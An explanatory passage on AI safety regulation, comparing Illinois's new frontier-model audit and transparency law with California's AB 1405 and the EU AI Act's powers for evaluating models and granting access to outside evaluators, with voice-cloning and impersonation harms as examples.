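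Illinois is the first American state to make audits compulsory, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Akerman explains that auditors will check whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, so the developer largely decides what they examine.

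The law requires those protocols to address catastrophic risks, which it defines almost exactly as California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Americans lose billions of dollars to impersonation scams each year, but those losses are spread across many separate crimes. Using a cloned voice to rob one pensioner falls far below the threshold, as does using a model to identify someone in a photo in order to stalk them.

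Another part of the law will require developers to publish, before releasing a model, whether it handles text or audio, its intended uses, and the general restrictions on it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. They can do this in a system card. A rule against cloning voices could therefore appear in a document required by law, which would give an evaluator a public claim to test. But the audit requirement does not make anyone measure how often the model breaks that rule.

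California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have auditors enrol with a state agency before doing AI audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct. This could help a developer's customers find a qualified auditor and avoid a dishonest one. The bill would not require audits of voice products.

The EU has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public security, fundamental rights or society, so it could cover a model that makes it easy to impersonate thousands of people before an election, but probably not a classifier that works badly in Icelandic. The EU's code of practice for these models also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators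 but does not define the term. If the Commission defined it to include classifier scores and permission to test finished products, evaluators could use the same access to examine safeguards for voices and faces.
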